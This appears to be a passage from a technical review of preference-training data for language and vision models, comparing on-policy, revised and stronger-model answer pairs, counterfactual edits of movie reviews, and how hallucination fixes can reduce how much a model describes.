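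In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison, keeping the rejected answers and changing only the preferred ones. They started from a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that hallucinated in 48.7% of its descriptions on the benchmark Object HalBench. Training with the dataset's reference answers as the preferred ones lowered the rate to 24.3%, and training with the model's own hallucination-free answers lowered it to 13.7%. This is good evidence that a model learns more from answers it was already likely to give. However, the reference answers were not made by revising the rejected ones, so these pairs resemble stronger-model pairs more than revised pairs.

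Yu and colleagues also prove that after a step of off-policy training, the policy's most probable wrong token remains more probable than the correct alternatives. The proof doesn't cover the correct token that appears in the training answer. Training on "two dogs" might therefore leave "a pair of dogs" less probable than a mistaken "three dogs", although "two dogs" itself could become more probable than "three dogs".

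Using only the policy's own answers can also exclude the prompts where a revision would help most. Yu and colleagues, for example, drop every prompt for which all five sampled answers contain a hallucination. A developer could train on revisions first and on sampled pairs afterwards. Yu and colleagues follow a similar order, training for one round on reference answers and then for one on the policy's own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* notes that researchers seldom use the reverse order, probably because it ends with the off-policy data they were trying to avoid.

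### When the source gives away the label

A model can also find a preferred answer fairly easy to learn and still learn the wrong thing from it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They used the same 10,000 prompts each time and changed only the source of the answers. They then gave each model 100 harmful prompts and used GPT-4o to judge what share produced a fully harmful answer. The table gives the average for the six models.

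| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's best, by a reward model | Policy's worst | 14.3% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the pool | 22.2% |
| Dataset's own, chosen by people | Dataset's own, rejected by people | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o's | Policy's | 53.8% |
| A larger open model's | Policy's | 54.8% |
| Dataset's own, chosen by people | Policy's | 56.5% |

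Pairing GPT-4o's answers with the policy's own led to more than three times as many harmful answers as using the policy's answers alone. Pairing the policy's answers with the dataset's, which came from much weaker models, worked just as badly (last row), which suggests that GPT-4o's strength was not the problem. In all three of the bottom rows, the policy's answer is always the rejected one, so the policy can lower the loss by learning to sound like another model.

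A developer might not notice this problem, because the recipes had nearly identical averages on five general benchmarks. The training loss also looked excellent with GPT-4o's answers, falling almost to zero within the first few steps. With the policy's own answers, it fell slowly and stayed fairly high.

To measure how easy the answers were to tell apart, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly all preferred answers close to 1 and nearly all rejected answers close to 0. On the policy's own pairs, the scores overlapped. Across all the models and datasets, safety was best when the classifier did moderately well. If it did very badly, the pairs probably differed too little in safety to learn from.

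They couldn't find the feature that revealed which answers came from the dataset. One model gave 51% harmful answers after training on the dataset's preferred answers and its own rejected ones. The rate was 49% when they matched the answers' average lengths, 60% when they removed stray formatting and 53% when they matched how relevant the answers were. With only 100 test prompts, none of these is a clear change.

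The evidence has two gaps. The results table has no figures for the models before preference training, so the bad recipes may have made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer. The best recipe also used a reward model to choose the answers, while the GPT-4o recipe always treated GPT-4o's answer as better, so wrong labels may explain some of the difference between them. *InCo-DPO* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It reports that always rejecting the policy's answer gave worse results, because that answer was better on some prompts.

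GPT-4o also wrote its answers from scratch, so the result applies to revised pairs only by analogy. A revision that keeps most of the policy's words contains much less of the reviser's style for the policy to learn. But the analogy is closest in safety training, because a minimal edit can't turn instructions for making a weapon into a refusal. The reviser has to replace nearly the whole answer, so the pair is almost the same as one in which a stronger model wrote the preferred answer from scratch.

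### Keeping the reviser's style out

One precaution is to give the reviser a single fault to fix. *StageWell* (2026), which describes a Chinese dataset of supportive conversations, instructs the model to improve one named quality of the answer without changing its meaning, tone or length. Otherwise, the preferred answers might become warmer, longer and more specific at once.

Rewriting both answers with the same model also removes the difference in style between them. The HA-DPO method did this with GPT-4, but *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) points out that neither answer then sounds like the model being trained. When Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B after HA-DPO training, its hallucination rate on AMBER was 35.6%, slightly worse than the original model's 34.7%. Hallucinations fell considerably when 6,000 pairs closer to the model's own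 style were added to HA-DPO's 4,400, but this also more than doubled the data.

A developer can adapt the classifier test to revised pairs by giving the reviser answers that are already correct, having it return a version of each, and training a classifier to tell the versions from the originals. Because the originals have no errors to correct, accuracy well above 50% would mean that the reviser leaves a recognizable style. High accuracy on ordinary revised pairs is hard to interpret, since the classifier may be detecting the corrections themselves.

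### Edited movie reviews

Teaching models with minimal edits is an older idea than preference training. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, wanted classifiers to judge movie reviews by the opinions in them rather than by irrelevant clues such as the film's genre. They paid people to reverse the sentiment of reviews without making unnecessary changes. They trained a small neural network on the originals, the edited versions or both. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

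| Trained on | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| Edited reviews | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| Both | 81.7 | 92.0 |

The network trained on original reviews did little better than chance on the edited ones, so it must have relied heavily on words that the editors left alone. Training on both sets solved this, and genre no longer predicted the label. BERT, a larger pretrained model, did better on the edited reviews even without training on them.

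These results were promising, but the test reviews were edited in the same way as the training reviews. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether the benefit carried over to new material. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 8,300 examples, of which 1,700 were originals and the rest were edits. On sentences from different sources, this model did better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than one trained on 8,300 unedited examples.

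The model trained on edits did worse than either of the others on one test, which other researchers had built by adding "and false is not true" to sentences. The phrase doesn't change whether one sentence follows from another. The suspected cause is that the edits strengthened an existing link between negative words and contradiction. If editors often create a contradiction by inserting "not", a model can learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

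The edited data also had less variety, with about 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. Huang and colleagues assume that people take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one, and conclude that paying for edits has no obvious advantage. This part of their argument applies less to revised pairs, because a model usually does the revising and the ordinary alternative, a sampled pair, also has two answers to one prompt.

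### Faults that the edits leave alone

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses a simple model to explain why minimal edits can fail. An ideal edit changes every feature that determines the label and no others. In practice, editors often change only some of these features, because one or two changes are enough to flip the label.

Suppose reviewers express their opinions through both adjectives and star ratings, and editors change only the adjectives. A review that ends with "8 out of 10" then appears twice in the data, once labeled positive and once labeled negative. The classifier learns to ignore ratings, just as it learns to ignore genre.

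In Kaushik and colleagues' data, two people edited each review, and the positions they changed overlapped by only about 25% on average, and by 16% in the longest reviews. There were usually many ways to make a small edit, so any one edit probably left some relevant words untouched.

This problem is milder in preference training. Features that are the same in both answers cancel out of the margin, so a policy that already cites its sources won't stop just because the reviser never edited a citation, but it won't get better at citing them either. The problem is worse for a new reward model, which has no earlier training in judging answers. If it is trained only on revised pairs, it learns nothing about qualities the reviser never changed, so ordinary pairs should stay in its training data.

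In more recent experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained a small coding model to imitate minimal repairs. It fixed unfamiliar kinds of bug only about half as often as familiar ones.

In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of failure when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another open model that takes images. The preference pairs came from the model's own output, with labels from a larger model. DPO slightly improved the model's image descriptions on AMBER but lowered its accuracy from 83.9% to 71.8% on AMBER's other tasks, which ask for judgments about an image. With OPA-DPO instead, accuracy rose to 85.4%. A developer who corrects one kind of answer should therefore test the others too.

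The obvious remedy is to vary the edits more. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser edits that changed more of each review while keeping it similar to the original. In some settings, sentiment classifiers trained on these edits did better than those trained on careful human edits. In preference pairs, however, larger edits would bring back the irrelevant differences that revision is meant to remove, so it seems better to keep each edit small and vary the prompts, the faults and the ways of fixing them.

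### Fewer errors because the model says less

A model can avoid false statements by making fewer statements, and Yang and colleagues' results show signs of this. SFT on the corrected answers slightly raised the share of objects that the model mentioned, but preference training lowered it in every case, with or without SFT first. For the 7B model, the share fell from 51.6% before any training to 47.9% after both stages. The model also answered "yes" less often when asked whether an object was in a picture. The share of its "yes" answers that were correct rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but its overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%.

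Losing 4 points of coverage while cutting hallucination by two thirds is a good trade for many uses. The result was worse when Long and colleagues applied OPA-DPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their score is the harmonic mean of accuracy (the share of mentioned objects that are real) and coverage (the share of real objects that the model mentions). On AMBER, OPA-DPO lowered this score from 76.5 to 67.8, while plain DPO raised it to 77.7. Unless hallucinations increased, a score of 67.8 means that coverage fell from 64% to between 51% and 53%.

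This problem also occurs without revised pairs. Long and colleagues saw it most clearly in reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, where the average number of facts in a detailed description fell from 41.6 to 31.7 with one method and 24.3 with another. Both methods reward or penalize the whole answer. If a description contains nine true statements and one false one, the penalty falls on all ten, so a shorter description is the safest response.

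Their remedy is to score each clause separately. A clause that mentions an absent object gets a penalty, a clause that mentions a real object for the first time gets a reward, and a clause with no objects gets a small penalty. They used 5,000 images labeled for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object, so the program could check nearly everything the model was likely to mention. On AMBER, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the share of mentioned objects that were absent barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%.

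Revised pairs concentrate the penalty on false statements to some extent, because the true ones usually appear in both answers and their effects mostly cancel. What the policy learns depends on how the reviser fixes the false ones. If a description calls a blue scooter a red bicycle, the reviser can correct the object or delete the phrase. Both edits remove the error, and deletion is easier, but a policy trained on a dataset full of deletions learns to leave things out.

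The reviser's instructions should therefore ask for false claims to be replaced with true ones wherever the prompt or image supports it, and a developer can count how many edits only delete. Some pairs could also add an important detail that the policy missed, but these need to be a minority, because if every revision added something, the policy would learn to write longer answers. After training, the developer should measure coverage along with the error rate, since the error rate can fall either because the model has learned to recognize scooters or because it has stopped mentioning them.
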